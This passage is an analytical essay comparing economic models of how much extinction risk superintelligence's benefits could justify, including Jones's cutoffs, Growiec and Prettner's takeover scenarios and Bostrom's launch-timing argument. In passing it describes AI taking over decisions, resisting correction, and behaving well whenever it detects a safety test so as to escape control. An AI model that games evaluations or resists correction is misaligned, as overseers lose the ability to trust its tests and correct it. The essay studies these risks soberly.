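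Driverless cars are closer to saving lives, because each crash they prevent spares people at once. Waymo, the robotaxi company, analysed more than 270 million miles of its own driving up to June 2026 and found 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than among comparable human drivers, Fortune reported in November. That is not yet enough driving to measure deaths reliably, since American drivers kill somewhat more than one person per 100 million miles and would have caused only about three deaths over the same distance. The cars also have trouble with unusual situations. In November 2026 California barred them from freeways after several entered a construction closure. Still, road crashes kill about 1.2 million people a year worldwide, and much safer driverless cars could eventually prevent a large share of those deaths.

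AI-designed proteins are the furthest from helping patients. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that proteins based on designs by its general-purpose GPT-6.2 had shown evidence of binding to all five targets tested. About 11 per cent of the designs worked, according to UA.News. To become a medicine, a protein must also reach the right tissue, change the course of a disease and do little harm elsewhere. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market.

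### Which gains need superintelligence?

The case for building superintelligence should include only the benefits that people couldn't get more safely. Suppose narrower AI would cut cancer deaths by 40 per cent by 2050 and superintelligence would cut them by 90 per cent. Only the extra 50 percentage points would count in favour of building superintelligence.

AlphaFold and the systems that read mammograms or drive cars are narrow, and none of them could take over the world, however well it did its job. Relieving poverty depends mostly on money and competent government. AI that speeds up much of the economy while people still do the rest might produce growth of 4 or 5 per cent.

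Growth of 20 or 30 per cent, by contrast, would require advanced AI, because machines would have to do nearly all the work, including research. Automating AI research is also the usual route to superintelligence in the extinction argument. Amodei's compressed century falls somewhere in between. It needs AI experts that can run a whole research programme, but none of them has to be much cleverer than the best human biologist. A million of them working together at high speed might still amount to a superintelligence. Nobody knows whether slowing human ageing would require superintelligence or mainly decades of careful trials, which superintelligence could shorten only partly.

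Developers may find it hard to stop at narrow systems. A general model that can read the literature, write code and design a protein is more useful to a biologist than a tool that does only one of these. GPT-6.2's proteins suggest that general models are starting to do work that once needed specialised ones, though specialised models still helped supply the sequences and choose the candidates. Giving up general models would therefore slow some medical research.

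Narrow systems can be dangerous too, since someone could use a protein-design tool to make a toxin. But that tool has no plans of its own, and a government can restrict who uses it. A general system that runs laboratories, orders supplies and writes its own software could do more good, but it would also have many of the abilities needed to escape human control.

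## How much extinction risk would the gains justify?

If the largest gains come only with AI that might kill everyone, someone has to decide how much risk of extinction is worth taking. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Charles Jones, a Stanford University economist who studies growth, models this choice by imagining a planner who adds up everyone's welfare and decides whether to use the AI. Depending on a few assumptions, the highest risk the planner would accept ranges from none to almost certain extinction.

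### When to switch the AI off

In Jones's first model, AI makes consumption per person grow at a rate g for as long as it runs, but each year it has a probability δ of killing everyone. A planner chooses how many years, T, to run it. Running it for T years raises consumption from c₀ to c₀e^(gT), and humanity survives with probability e^(−δT). For simplicity, Jones assumes that all the growth and danger arrive at once and that survivors keep the higher level of consumption forever.

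The planner maximizes expected welfare, e^(−δT) × u(c), where u(c) is the utility of consuming c a year. Population size and the discount rate only multiply this by a constant, so they don't affect the choice.

Running the AI for one more year raises consumption by g × c. Each extra unit of consumption adds u′(c), the marginal utility, so the gain is g × c × u′(c). The loss is δ × u(c), because with probability δ people lose everything they would have enjoyed. The planner should keep going until the two are equal, which happens when

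u(c) / (c × u′(c)) = g / δ

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. US regulators value a life at about $10 million, and a 40-year-old might live another 40 years, so each year is worth about $250,000. Consumption per person is about $40,000 a year, which makes a year of life worth roughly six years of consumption.

Suppose g is 10 per cent and δ is 1 per cent, so the first year of AI raises consumption by 10 per cent and carries a 1 per cent chance of death. If a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption, taking that risk is like giving up 6 per cent of consumption, which is less than the gain. The trade gets worse as people get richer, because they have less use for extra consumption and more to lose by dying. When a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, the risk is like giving up 10 per cent, which equals the gain, and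 the planner switches the AI off.

If δ is 2 per cent, the risk in the first year alone is equivalent to losing 12 per cent of consumption, and the planner never switches the AI on. The planner switches it on only if the yearly risk is below about 1.7 per cent.

### How much richer people can usefully get

How long the AI should run depends on how fast the value of life rises with consumption, and so on the curvature of utility, γ. Jones uses a standard formula:

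u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1−γ), or ū + ln c when γ is 1

He sets the utility of being dead at zero. When γ is above 1, the second term is negative, so without the constant ū, being alive would always have lower utility than being dead. He chooses ū so that a year of life is worth six years of consumption today.

Consumption, c, is measured here so that the American average is 1. If γ is 2, ū is 7 and utility is 7 − 1/c. An average American then has a utility of 6, and even infinite consumption would raise it only to 7, a gain of one sixth. If γ is 3, the gain would be only one twelfth. If utility is logarithmic, it rises without limit as consumption grows.

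With logarithmic utility, the value of a year of life is 6 + ln c. To reach 10, ln c has to rise by 4, so consumption has to grow about 55-fold. With γ at 2, the value is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption has risen by only 57 per cent.

| Curvature (γ) | Years of AI if δ is 1% | Rise in consumption | Chance of extinction | Years of AI if δ is 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic) | 40 | 55-fold | 33% | 0 |
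| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% | 0 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% | 0 |

American output per person has grown about 18-fold since 1870. A planner with logarithmic utility would accept a one-in-three chance of human extinction in exchange for three times that growth.

Empirical estimates of γ are often around 1.5. At that value, Jones's formula gives about eight years of AI and an 8 per cent chance of extinction. But economists base these estimates on things like how people spread their spending over their lives or choose between ordinary gambles. Nobody has observed how much people enjoy being 55 times richer, or how they would bet on the survival of humanity.

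### Deciding once

People may not be able to switch advanced AI off after four and a half years. In Jones's second model, the planner makes a single decision. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. Otherwise AI brings faster growth for ever and perhaps longer lives as well. The existential risk cutoff is the probability of extinction at which using AI and doing without it are equally good:

cutoff = 1 − (welfare without AI / welfare with AI that works)

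Without AI, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and background mortality is 1 per cent a year, which implies a life expectancy of 100 years. The planner discounts the future by a further 1 per cent a year, so each year counts for 2 per cent less than the one before.

When γ is 2, total welfare would be 7 / 0.02, or 350, if everyone were at the ceiling of 7 from the start. But people start below the ceiling and approach it slowly at 2 per cent growth, which lowers the total by 1 / (0.02 + 0.02), or 25, to 325. With growth of 10 per cent, the reduction is only 1 / (0.02 + 0.10), or about 8, which leaves 342. The cutoff is then 1 − 325/342, or 4.9 per cent.

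| What AI brings if it works | Welfare (γ = 2) | Cutoff, γ = 1.01 | Cutoff, γ = 2 | Cutoff, γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 342 | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite consumption at once | 350 | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10% growth, mortality halved | 458 | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |
| Infinite consumption, mortality halved | 467 | 95% | 30% | 27% |

Infinite consumption is hardly better than 10 per cent growth because both bring people close to the same ceiling on well-being. Ordinary growth would also get them there, but later. If AI only doubled growth to 4 per cent, which is closer to what optimistic economists expect, the highest acceptable extinction risk would be about 2.5 per cent.

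With logarithmic utility, the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite consumption. Jones finds this unappealing, as most people would. The result suggests that logarithmic utility, though useful for comparing ordinary incomes, is unreliable for extreme ones.

### Why longer life changes the answer

Halving mortality raises the cutoff at γ = 2 from 4.9 to 29 per cent, far more than infinite wealth does, because extra years of life don't lose their value the way extra income does. In slides from a talk, Jones (2025) explains, "Each person dies from cancer or dies from A.I." Someone who cares only about staying alive considers the sum of the two risks, regardless of which is larger.

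If a woman who expects to live another 40 years valued every year equally, she would accept up to a 50 per cent chance that an AI would kill her today, provided it would otherwise give her 80 years. The cutoff in the model is lower because she discounts the extra years, most of which are far away.

The model's assumptions are favourable to AI, however. Mortality halves on the first day, which doubles life expectancy to 200, but new medicines would take time to develop and test. If growth rose at once but mortality stayed the same for 20 years before halving, Jones's formula would give a cutoff of about 23 per cent.

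The cutoff also falls if narrower, safer AI could provide some of the same gain. If the safer AI could cut mortality from 1 to 0.75 per cent a year, and only the dangerous kind could cut it to 0.5 per cent, the cutoff would be about 18 per cent. If the safer AI could deliver the whole improvement, the cutoff would be back below 5 per cent.

### Caring more about the future

When AI brings only wealth, a planner who discounts the future less accepts less extinction risk. Jones lowered the discount rate so that each year counted for 0.55 per cent less than the one before, and at γ = 2 the cutoff for infinite consumption fell from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent. The cutoff approaches zero as the discount rate does. For a patient planner, AI only shortens the wait for riches that ordinary growth would bring anyway, while extinction destroys a very long future.

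But if AI also halves mortality, the same change raises the cutoff from 30 to 91 per cent. In the model, the birth rate stays the same when mortality falls, so the population grows faster for ever. A planner who hardly discounts the future counts the enormous number of additional people this would produce, and so will accept a very high risk of extinction for the chance that they will exist.

Jones recognises that permanently faster population growth is a strange thing to rely on, and gives another example. In it, the same number of people are born each year but live twice as long, so the population eventually doubles. A planner who doesn't discount the future at all then accepts up to a 50 per cent risk of extinction.

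Both examples still count a larger population as a gain. If people had fewer children as they lived longer, keeping the population the same size with AI as without it, this planner would see no benefit in longer lives, because just as many people would be alive each year. The cutoff for 10 per cent growth would return to 4.9 per cent. A selfish person would still accept a risk of up to 29 per cent, because the extra years would be hers. The high cutoff is therefore better supported by a person-affecting view, where the people alive now matter most, than by an impersonal view.

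The way a planner values population can by itself change how much extinction risk is acceptable. In the blog post *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, harsimony (2024) assumed that AI would raise population growth from 1 to 2 per cent a year. The cutoff for acceptable risk was 52 per cent if every additional person counted fully, but only 8 per cent if additional people counted for less and less as the population grew.

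### Rich gamblers and poor ones

People with different incomes should accept different levels of risk from AI, even if they agree about the facts. In the first model, AI that grows the economy by 10 per cent a year is worth using as long as the yearly extinction risk is below 10 per cent divided by the value of a year of life. With γ at 2, the limit is 1.7 per cent for an average American, 4 per cent for someone who consumes half as much, and 0.8 per cent for someone who consumes twice as much.

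Gilson reports Jones's suggestion that poor countries might therefore tolerate more risk than rich ones. That is plausible, but the formula stops making sense at low incomes. Utility of 7 − 1/c is negative for anyone who consumes less than a seventh of the American average, or about $5,700 a year. Billions of people live on less than that, and they don't regard their lives as worse than death. The cutoffs are estimates for a rich country, and a planner for the whole world would need a different formula.

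Poor people would also have to receive the gains. In the model, everyone gets the same rise in consumption, but if most of the gains went to the owners of AI companies, everyone else would bear the risk of extinction for little benefit.

The people who will decide are mostly very rich. On this model, a billionaire is so close to the ceiling on utility that faster growth is worth almost nothing to him, so he should be more cautious than anyone. If he is not, he may hope to live much longer, or he may have a greater appetite for risk than most people, as Jones suspects of AI entrepreneurs. Growiec and Prettner also expect a few political leaders and heads of AI companies to decide for everyone, and judge from their public behaviour that these people have unusually little fear of existential risk.

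Competition can push even cautious people into the gamble. According to Gilson (2026), Jones compares the AI companies to players in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does what is best for itself and all end up worse off. If five companies each added one percentage point to the chance of extinction, a planner with a cutoff of 4.9 per cent would stop all five. But a single company that stopped would lose its whole business and lower the risk only from 5 to 4 per cent. It might also justify continuing by telling itself that it was more careful than the other four.

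### When the danger comes later

In Jones's second model, humanity is safe once it has survived the first day. Growiec and Prettner consider what happens if AI kills people later. They assume that growth can become explosive only if AI takes over the most important decisions, because waiting for people to decide would slow growth. AI could then cause extinction either because it has the wrong goals from the start or because it starts with good goals but resists correction when circumstances change.

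They write the chance of catastrophe as

p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Here p₁ is the chance that someone builds advanced AI, p₂ that it takes over, p₃ that its goals are wrong from the start, and p₄ that an AI with good goals later proves impossible to correct. If each is 50 per cent, the total risk is about 19 per cent. People with very different views can arrive at the same total. One person may think AI will almost certainly take over but will probably treat people well, while another thinks a takeover is unlikely but would usually be fatal.

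Their main results assume that γ is 1.5, the discount rate is 3 per cent and AI raises growth to 30 per cent a year.

| How extinction would happen | When the planner would still build the AI |
|---|---|
| It is certain, but comes later | If it comes at least 196 years after the takeover |
| It may happen immediately, because the AI has the wrong goals | If the chance is below 0.28% |
| It may happen after 50 years, because people can't correct the AI | If the chance is below 1.2%, with almost no immediate risk |
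| The yearly risk keeps rising as people consume more | Practically never |

With logarithmic utility, the same planner would accept a 45 per cent chance of immediate extinction, or certain extinction 42 years after the takeover. The acceptable risk again depends more on the curvature of utility than on almost anything else.

The 0.28 per cent is surprisingly low. With the same curvature, Jones's formula gives a cutoff of about 17 per cent for infinite consumption, even without longer lives. The results differ mainly because Jones bases the value of life on what Americans pay for safety, while Growiec and Prettner set utility at zero when people consume just enough to survive.

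That would be reasonable if the figure for bare survival were realistic. But the results fit a starting consumption of about 47,000 times that level, as though someone could live on a dollar a year. On that scale people already have more than 99 per cent of the maximum possible welfare, so AI can add almost nothing. If bare survival costs about $1,000 a year instead, the same formula gives a cutoff of about 9 per cent. The figures in the table are therefore too strict, though the scenarios are still useful. A company that tested its AI thoroughly before release could rule out some immediate dangers and still miss one that builds up over decades.

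### How much to spend on lowering the risk

The cutoffs treat the danger as fixed. In Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, AI is coming anyway, and people choose how much to pay to make it less dangerous. They should keep spending until an additional dollar buys only a dollar's worth of safety. This gives

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V

Here s is the share of income to spend on safety, δ is the risk of extinction, and V is the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption. η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent. American consumption was $56,000 per person in 2023, so a life worth $10 million equals about 180 years of consumption. Jones assumes a 1 per cent risk and guesses that η is 0.01. This gives 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018, so people should spend about 1.8 per cent of GDP on safety.

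His fuller model assumes a 1 per cent risk of extinction at the end of ten years. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. In the baseline case, the best choice is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67 per cent. Halving either the risk or the value of a life reduces the optimal spending to 8.3 per cent. Including one future generation as large as today's population raises it to 29.5 per cent.

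Jones also ran the model 10 million times with different inputs, such as risks between 0 and 2 per cent. The best amount to spend on reducing the risk averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP, and it was at least 1 per cent in about two-thirds of the runs. In a third of the runs it was zero, usually because the risk was small and spending did little to reduce it.

He compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4 per cent of GDP in response to a disease that would kill roughly 0.3 per cent of people. That response shows that a country will accept large economic losses when it believes many of its people might die, though he doesn't claim that 4 per cent was the right amount.

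The baseline result doesn't fit Jones's own value of life, however. Spending 15.8 per cent of GDP for ten years would cost each American about $134,000. Jones values removing the entire 1 per cent risk at $100,000 per person, and this spending would remove only a third of it. The mismatch seems to arise because the model measures spending against ten years' income but enters the value of life in single years' income, so each life counts about ten times too much. If this were corrected, a dollar spent in the baseline case would bring only about 40 cents of benefit, and the best amount to spend would be zero. The average across the simulations would also be much lower. The 1.8 per cent has a similar problem, since it comes to about $1,000 per person in total rather than every year.

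Some spending may still be worthwhile, because its effectiveness is also a guess. There is no particular reason to think that removing a quarter of the risk would take a whole year's GDP, about $30 trillion. A simpler test is to ask how much a given budget would have to reduce the risk to be worth spending. One per cent of American GDP for ten years is about $3.1 trillion. At $10 million a life, that is worth spending to prevent 310,000 expected deaths, or 0.09 per cent of the US population. The programme would therefore be worth the cost if it lowered the chance of extinction from 1 per cent to 0.91 per cent, even counting only American lives.

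Nobody knows whether $3.1 trillion could do that, and at first there wouldn't be enough safety researchers to spend it well. Smaller sums are much easier to justify, since an extra $1 billion is worth spending if it lowers the chance of extinction by one in 3.4 million. The world spent only a little over $100 million on reducing existential risk from AI in 2024, according to an estimate in DT Next's *Future-proofing*. The case for spending many times more is strong even if 8 or 16 per cent of GDP is far too much.

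Growiec and Prettner reach still larger numbers because their planner has so much future wealth to protect. With logarithmic utility and 30 per cent growth, the planner would give up 87.5 per cent of consumption every year to avoid a 10 per cent chance of immediate extinction. In theory, eight years of such growth would make up for the loss, but most people living through those years couldn't survive on an eighth of their income.

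### Made-up risks and the value of being dead

Jones describes the yearly risks of 1 and 2 per cent in his first model as "completely made up", yet the result depends heavily on them. Under logarithmic utility, a risk of 1 per cent leads to 40 years of AI, while 2 per cent leads to none. His second model instead calculates a cutoff for acceptable risk, but applying it still requires an estimate of the real risk. Expert estimates lie on both sides of every cutoff in his table.

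The sizes of the benefit and the risk are also connected, since both depend on how capable the AI is. Combining an optimist's forecast of the benefits with a sceptic's estimate of the risk would be a mistake, because the sceptic may think the risk is low only because he expects AI to achieve little.

Setting the value of death at zero is harmless in itself, since any other number would give the same result if every other value shifted by the same amount. But existential risk also includes futures in which people survive and permanently lose control, and these needn't be worth zero. If such a future were worth −3 a year, on the scale where life in America today is worth 6, the cutoff for 10 per cent growth would fall from 4.9 to 3.4 per cent. If people lost control but lived tolerably, at +3, the cutoff would instead rise to 8.7 per cent.

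Economists estimate the value of a year of life from people's choices about small risks, such as how much extra pay workers demand for a slightly more dangerous job. Someone who accepts $100 for a one-in-100,000 chance of death won't necessarily accept $1 million for a one-in-ten chance. Jones's formula allows for some of this, because each additional dollar is worth less to a richer person. But it doesn't show whether people think about large risks the same way as small ones, or whether they would want anyone to take such a risk on their behalf.

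### One death in ten, or one chance in ten for everyone

Jones treats the certain death of a tenth of the population as equal to a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies. Each person has the same chance of dying in both cases, and the expected number of deaths is the same, about 800 million. He acknowledges that many people feel the chance of everyone dying is worse, and that accounting for this could lower his cutoffs.

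There is good reason for the feeling even if we don't give great weight to distant generations. Survivors can rebuild after an ordinary disaster, as Europeans did after the Black Death, but extinction leaves nobody to rebuild. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) expresses this difference through discount rates. If ordinary causes kill 1 per cent of people a year and the yearly risk of extinction is 0.1 per cent, a selfish person discounts the future by the sum, 1.1 per cent. A family that replaces each member who dies discounts it by only 0.1 per cent, because having children protects the family against individual deaths but not against extinction.

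The paradox in the title is that people who learn of a higher extinction risk become less patient, and so less willing to invest in preventing it. Avoiding a disaster this year is worth less to someone who expects another to kill everyone soon afterwards. But this applies mainly to temporary protection, because a permanent solution to alignment would remove the later danger too and give people more reason to be patient.

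The distinction matters most for the 29 per cent cutoff, which depends on accepting a risk of death from AI in exchange for fewer deaths from cancer and heart disease. Halving ordinary mortality lowers the selfish person's discount rate from 1.1 to 0.6 per cent, making the future worth almost twice as much to them, but leaves the family's rate at 0.1 per cent. The family's members would still be glad to see their grandparents live longer, but they would have much less reason to risk the whole family for it.

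## What does delay cost, and what does it buy?

Besides spending money to lower the risk from advanced AI, people could delay building it until safety research had made it less dangerous. But about 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, and advanced AI might have saved many of those who would die during the delay.

Those 62 million are just under 0.8 per cent of the world's population. If advanced AI would have saved them all, a year's delay reduces expected deaths only if it lowers the chance that AI kills everyone by more than about 0.8 percentage points. This threshold is probably too high, because even very good medicine would not prevent every death. It also ignores how many extra years each survivor would get, and the case for speed depends mostly on those years.

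### A risky operation

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes that case from a person-affecting view. He compares building superintelligence to heart surgery, which he thinks is a better analogy than the Russian roulette other writers had used. A patient with severe heart disease may die on the operating table, but without the operation she will probably die within months, and if it succeeds she could live for many years. She might do better to wait for a more skilful surgeon, if her heart lasts that long.

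His first calculation compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. If superintelligence kept everyone's annual risk of death at 0.07 per cent, the rate for a healthy 20-year-old, the average person would have 1,400 years left. If the launch has probability P of killing everyone, each person's expected remaining life is (1 − P) × 1,400 years. This is more than 40 years as long as P is below 1 − 40/1,400, or 97 per cent.

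The threshold is so high because Bostrom assumes that superintelligence would stop ageing. If it added only 20 years, the threshold would be 1 − 40/60, or 33 per cent. If it only eliminated cancer, adding about three years, the threshold would be 7 per cent.

Answering a critic, Bostrom wrote that the calculation shows only that, on the stated assumptions, a launch would raise life expectancy at any risk up to 97 per cent. He does not say that a risk that high is acceptable, and he says the paper doesn't by itself support any particular policy. A note at the top of the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* adds that finding the best date overall would require considering other important factors, including the impersonal view.

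### When waiting pays

The more useful question is how long to wait. Suppose that launching today would kill everyone with probability P, that safety progress lowers P by a fraction r each year, and that background mortality is m. Someone alive today benefits only if she lives until the launch and the launch goes well. Waiting another year lowers her chance of being there by a fraction m. It also raises the chance of success, 1 − P, by rP, which is a proportional gain of rP/(1 − P). Waiting pays as long as

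rP / (1 − P) > m

Bostrom sets m at 2.5 per cent, because people who die at that constant yearly rate live another 40 years on average. If r is 10 per cent and P is 50 per cent, waiting a year improves the chance of success by 10 per cent, which is well above the 2.5 per cent lost to deaths. The gain shrinks as the risk falls. At P = 20 per cent it is 0.10 × 0.20 / 0.80, or 2.5 per cent, which only equals the loss, so waiting has no net benefit.

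Reducing the risk of a bad outcome from 50 to 20 per cent takes about nine years. On these assumptions, a fifth of the people alive at the start would have died by then, but the others would have an 80 per cent chance of a good outcome. Waiting would therefore raise each person's chance of living to enjoy superintelligence from 50 to about 64 per cent.

This rule leaves out the years people live while they wait, which count slightly in favour of delay. Bostrom's full formula includes them and gives a break-even risk of 18.6 per cent and a wait of 9.4 years. The difference is small because a few years of ordinary life are worth little compared with 1,400 years.

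| Safety progress per year | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Very slow and very fast safety progress both favour an early launch. If research achieves almost nothing, people die during the delay while the risk barely falls. If research works quickly, the risk soon falls enough to launch. The longest delays make sense between these extremes, when the initial risk is high and research lowers it steadily but slowly.

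Bostrom credits Damon Binder with a simpler timing model from 2021. Binder weighed the risk from AI against other threats to humanity, such as nuclear war and engineered diseases, so m is the yearly chance that one of these destroys everyone. If that chance is 0.1 per cent and r is still 10 per cent, the break-even risk is 1 per cent, and the wait from a starting risk of 50 per cent is about 39 years. The arithmetic is the same as before, but the answer changes because Binder's rule is meant to protect humanity as a whole rather than the people now alive, as Bostrom's is.

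Binder also noticed that safety research could expose humanity to risk by prompting a launch. Suppose a company's leaders care only about their own survival and would launch once the risk fell to 20 per cent. Research that lowered the risk from 30 to 15 per cent could lead them to launch when they would otherwise have waited, and humanity would then face the 15 per cent risk.

### How fast people really die

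A constant death rate of 2.5 per cent gives the right average lifespan but overstates deaths in the near future. It implies about 200 million deaths in the first year, more than three times the actual number, because most people alive today are fairly young and will die decades from now.

If m is set to today's actual death rate of 0.8 per cent, the break-even risk falls from 20 to about 7 per cent, and the best wait when the risk starts at 50 per cent grows from nine years to about 19. Nineteen years is somewhat too long, because the death rate among people now alive will rise as they age. On Bostrom's other assumptions, the best wait is therefore between nine and 19 years.

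The exact launch date also matters less than the formula's precision suggests. One reader who reprogrammed the model calculated what would happen if people gave up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. Under Bostrom's formula, if the initial risk were 50 per cent and safety progress 10 per cent a year, they could wait almost 20 years instead of 9.4. The chance of extinction at launch would fall from about 19 to 6 per cent, and life expectancy would still be more than 800 years.

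### Discounting, better lives and caution

Few people value a year of life in the 31st century as much as next year. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about as much as 33 undiscounted years, and one of 40 years is worth 18. Discounting therefore lowers the threshold for launching now rather than never from 97 to 44 per cent, which is much closer to Jones's cutoff for halved mortality.

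Superintelligence might also make life better, which usually favours an earlier date. The effect is limited, because even an infinitely good future is worth waiting for if the wait makes people much more likely to reach it. Discounting the future otherwise favours a later date, because impatient people care less about living for centuries. If life would improve greatly, discounting can favour an earlier date instead, because impatient people also want the better life to start soon.

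Most people are cautious about gambling with their lives as well. Bostrom observes that few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately. He allows for this caution by making extra years count for less in a life that is already long. He uses a curvature of 0.26, which is typical in health economics and far lower than the 1 to 3 that Jones uses for consumption.

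The next table starts from a 50 per cent risk and 10 per cent safety progress. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Assumption | Best wait |
|---|---|
| All years of life count equally | 9.4 years |
| A 3% discount rate | 11.3 years |
| Life after a successful launch is twice as good | 6.7 years |
| Extra years lose some of their value | 8.4 years |

None of these changes moves the launch date by more than a few years. But after the 8.4-year wait, the launch would still have a 21 per cent chance of killing everyone. Bostrom's delays are "modest" partly because he considers a risk of that size worth taking.

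### A short pause at the end

Safety progress is unlikely to be steady. Before advanced AI exists, researchers have to study weaker systems and guess how their methods will carry over. Once it exists, they can test it under controlled conditions and use it for safety research. Bostrom expects a burst of progress at that point, followed by slower gains as the easier problems run out.

In one of his scenarios, the risk is 50 per cent when the system is ready. It falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year for the first three and a half months, reaching 35 per cent, and at 25 per cent a year for the next twelve months, reaching 26 per cent. After that, it falls at 5 per cent a year. Another year's wait would then improve the chance of success by 1.8 per cent (0.05 × 0.26 / 0.74), less than the 2.5 per cent lost by waiting, so the best pause lasts about 1.3 years.

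If time after the system exists is worth more than time before, it can make sense to hurry at first and pause later, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". For example, when advanced AI is five years away and would start with a 20 per cent risk, the best plan in the model is to build it at once, if that were possible, and then pause for 1.3 years.

The advice depends on the burst of progress, and nobody has measured how large it would be. It also assumes that whoever builds the system will be in a position to stop. Bostrom thinks the most attractive pause is one in which the leading company uses up part of its lead, because it needs no new government powers and ends by itself when a rival catches up. But he notes that nobody can tell who is ahead and that leads last only a few months. A company could easily build the system as advised and then be unable to pause.

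Safety tests would let the company launch early if the results are good and keep working if they are bad. Bostrom models a company that at first considers seven levels of risk, from 1 to 99 per cent, equally likely. It tests the system whenever safety work has lowered the risk by another fifth, and the system fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 to 5.1 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 23 to 21 per cent. In another, it shortens the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and slightly raises the risk.

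These tests help only a little because they are weak. A system with a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone would pass four times out of five. Real tests might be better, or they might be worse, since a system that aimed to escape control would have reason to behave well whenever it detected a test. The results also matter only if a company is willing to act on them.

### Who should want it sooner?

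An 80-year-old American man has about a 6 per cent chance of dying in the next year. If he cared only about his own survival and r were 10 per cent, by the simple rule he should stop waiting once the risk from AI fell to 38 per cent. A healthy 20-year-old has a 0.07 per cent chance of dying in the next year, so on the same assumptions she should wait until the risk was below 1 per cent. She should stop somewhat earlier if the rule is adjusted for her death rate rising as she ages.

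Bostrom concludes that people who are old or sick should generally prefer an earlier launch. So should people who are poor or miserable, because they have less to lose and more to gain. Many philosophers and economists give extra weight to benefits for those who are worst off, and on that view the best launch date for society is also earlier. Although poor countries have younger populations, people there still have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries.

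Like Jones's suggestion that poor countries might accept more risk, this argument assumes that the poor would share in the benefits. A farmer in Malawi who can't afford an existing medicine has little reason to expect to get a new one when it first appears.

Some people also think that a life of about 70 years is complete and that living longer adds little. Bostrom calls this the "full cup" view and accepts that it would favour a much later date for superintelligence, since the young would have most to lose and nobody would gain much from living for centuries. He rejects it because old age now usually brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might end. He also cites a 1998 study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a year of life in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people want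 to go on living, but it does not show that they would risk their grandchildren's lives to do so.

### Now or never?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think the surgery analogy starts from a false choice. Writing for both of them in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Yudkowsky says it would be a great tragedy if humanity never built superintelligence. They want people to take the time to do it properly. More of the sick and the old would die during a delay if superintelligence would have saved them, but Yudkowsky and Soares expect a rushed superintelligence to kill those same people along with everyone else.

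They also argue that the sick have better hopes than superintelligence. Gene therapy and cancer vaccines don't depend on it, and narrow AI can speed up medical research. If such research halved background mortality from 2.5 to 1.25 per cent, the break-even risk under the simple rule would fall from 20 per cent to 11, and the wait from a starting risk of 50 per cent would grow from nine years to 15. Bostrom accepts the principle. He writes that if people could expect a drug within five years that slowed age-related decline by 90 per cent, it might be best to wait 50 years for superintelligence. But he doesn't estimate how likely such a drug is, which is a large gap given how closely the paper models safety progress.

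Their third alternative is to preserve the brains of people who die, in the hope that future doctors can revive them. If this worked half the time for everyone, it would lengthen the best wait about as much as halving mortality would. But nobody has revived a preserved human brain, and hardly anyone signs up. When readers raised the idea, Bostrom replied that present methods might already preserve enough of a brain, but he saw formidable social obstacles to their wide use.

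Much of the disagreement is about the facts. Yudkowsky and Soares believe that superintelligence built with current methods would almost certainly kill everyone. If the initial risk is 99 per cent, the best choice in Bostrom's basic model is to wait about 16 years with 10 per cent safety progress, about 36 years with 1 per cent, and never to launch with no progress. Someone who accepted both Bostrom's ethics and Yudkowsky and Soares's estimate of the danger would therefore still oppose a launch today.

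Bostrom's other, practical answer is that a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire in more than a dozen ways. Research might move to less scrupulous companies or countries, or governments might exempt their armed forces and so shift work towards weapons. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so that AI leapt ahead when it ended. A temporary ban could become permanent, because each generation of decision-makers might be healthy enough to prefer waiting a little longer. These risks are good reasons to design a pause carefully, but Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely any of them is, so they don't show that pausing would be worse than going ahead.

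### Children, posterity and consent

Many readers of the forum version objected that ordinary people want more than long lives for themselves. They also want their children to be happy and humanity to continue, and some want to live in a world they can still understand. A grandmother with a year to live might gain from an immediate launch and still be horrified by it.

Bostrom considers affection within families and finds that its effects roughly cancel out. A grandmother may accept a later date for her grandson's sake, but he may want an earlier one for hers. This is reasonable when the only question is which of them lives longer, but it leaves out the wish that somebody should survive. For someone who cares most about the family's survival, as in Growiec and Prettner's example, the right death rate is closer to Binder's 0.1 per cent than to Bostrom's 2.5.

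Bostrom replied that humanity's survival belongs in an analysis from the impersonal view, which he had taken in earlier papers and left out of this one. He wouldn't defend the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but he thinks it may be part of a more plausible mixture of views and that its implications are worth knowing. He added that governments come closer to serving their living citizens than to serving all possible future people equally. That is true, but it doesn't mean they give future people no weight. They plan nuclear waste storage thousands of years ahead, and few voters would be indifferent to whether humanity was extinct or flourishing in a century.

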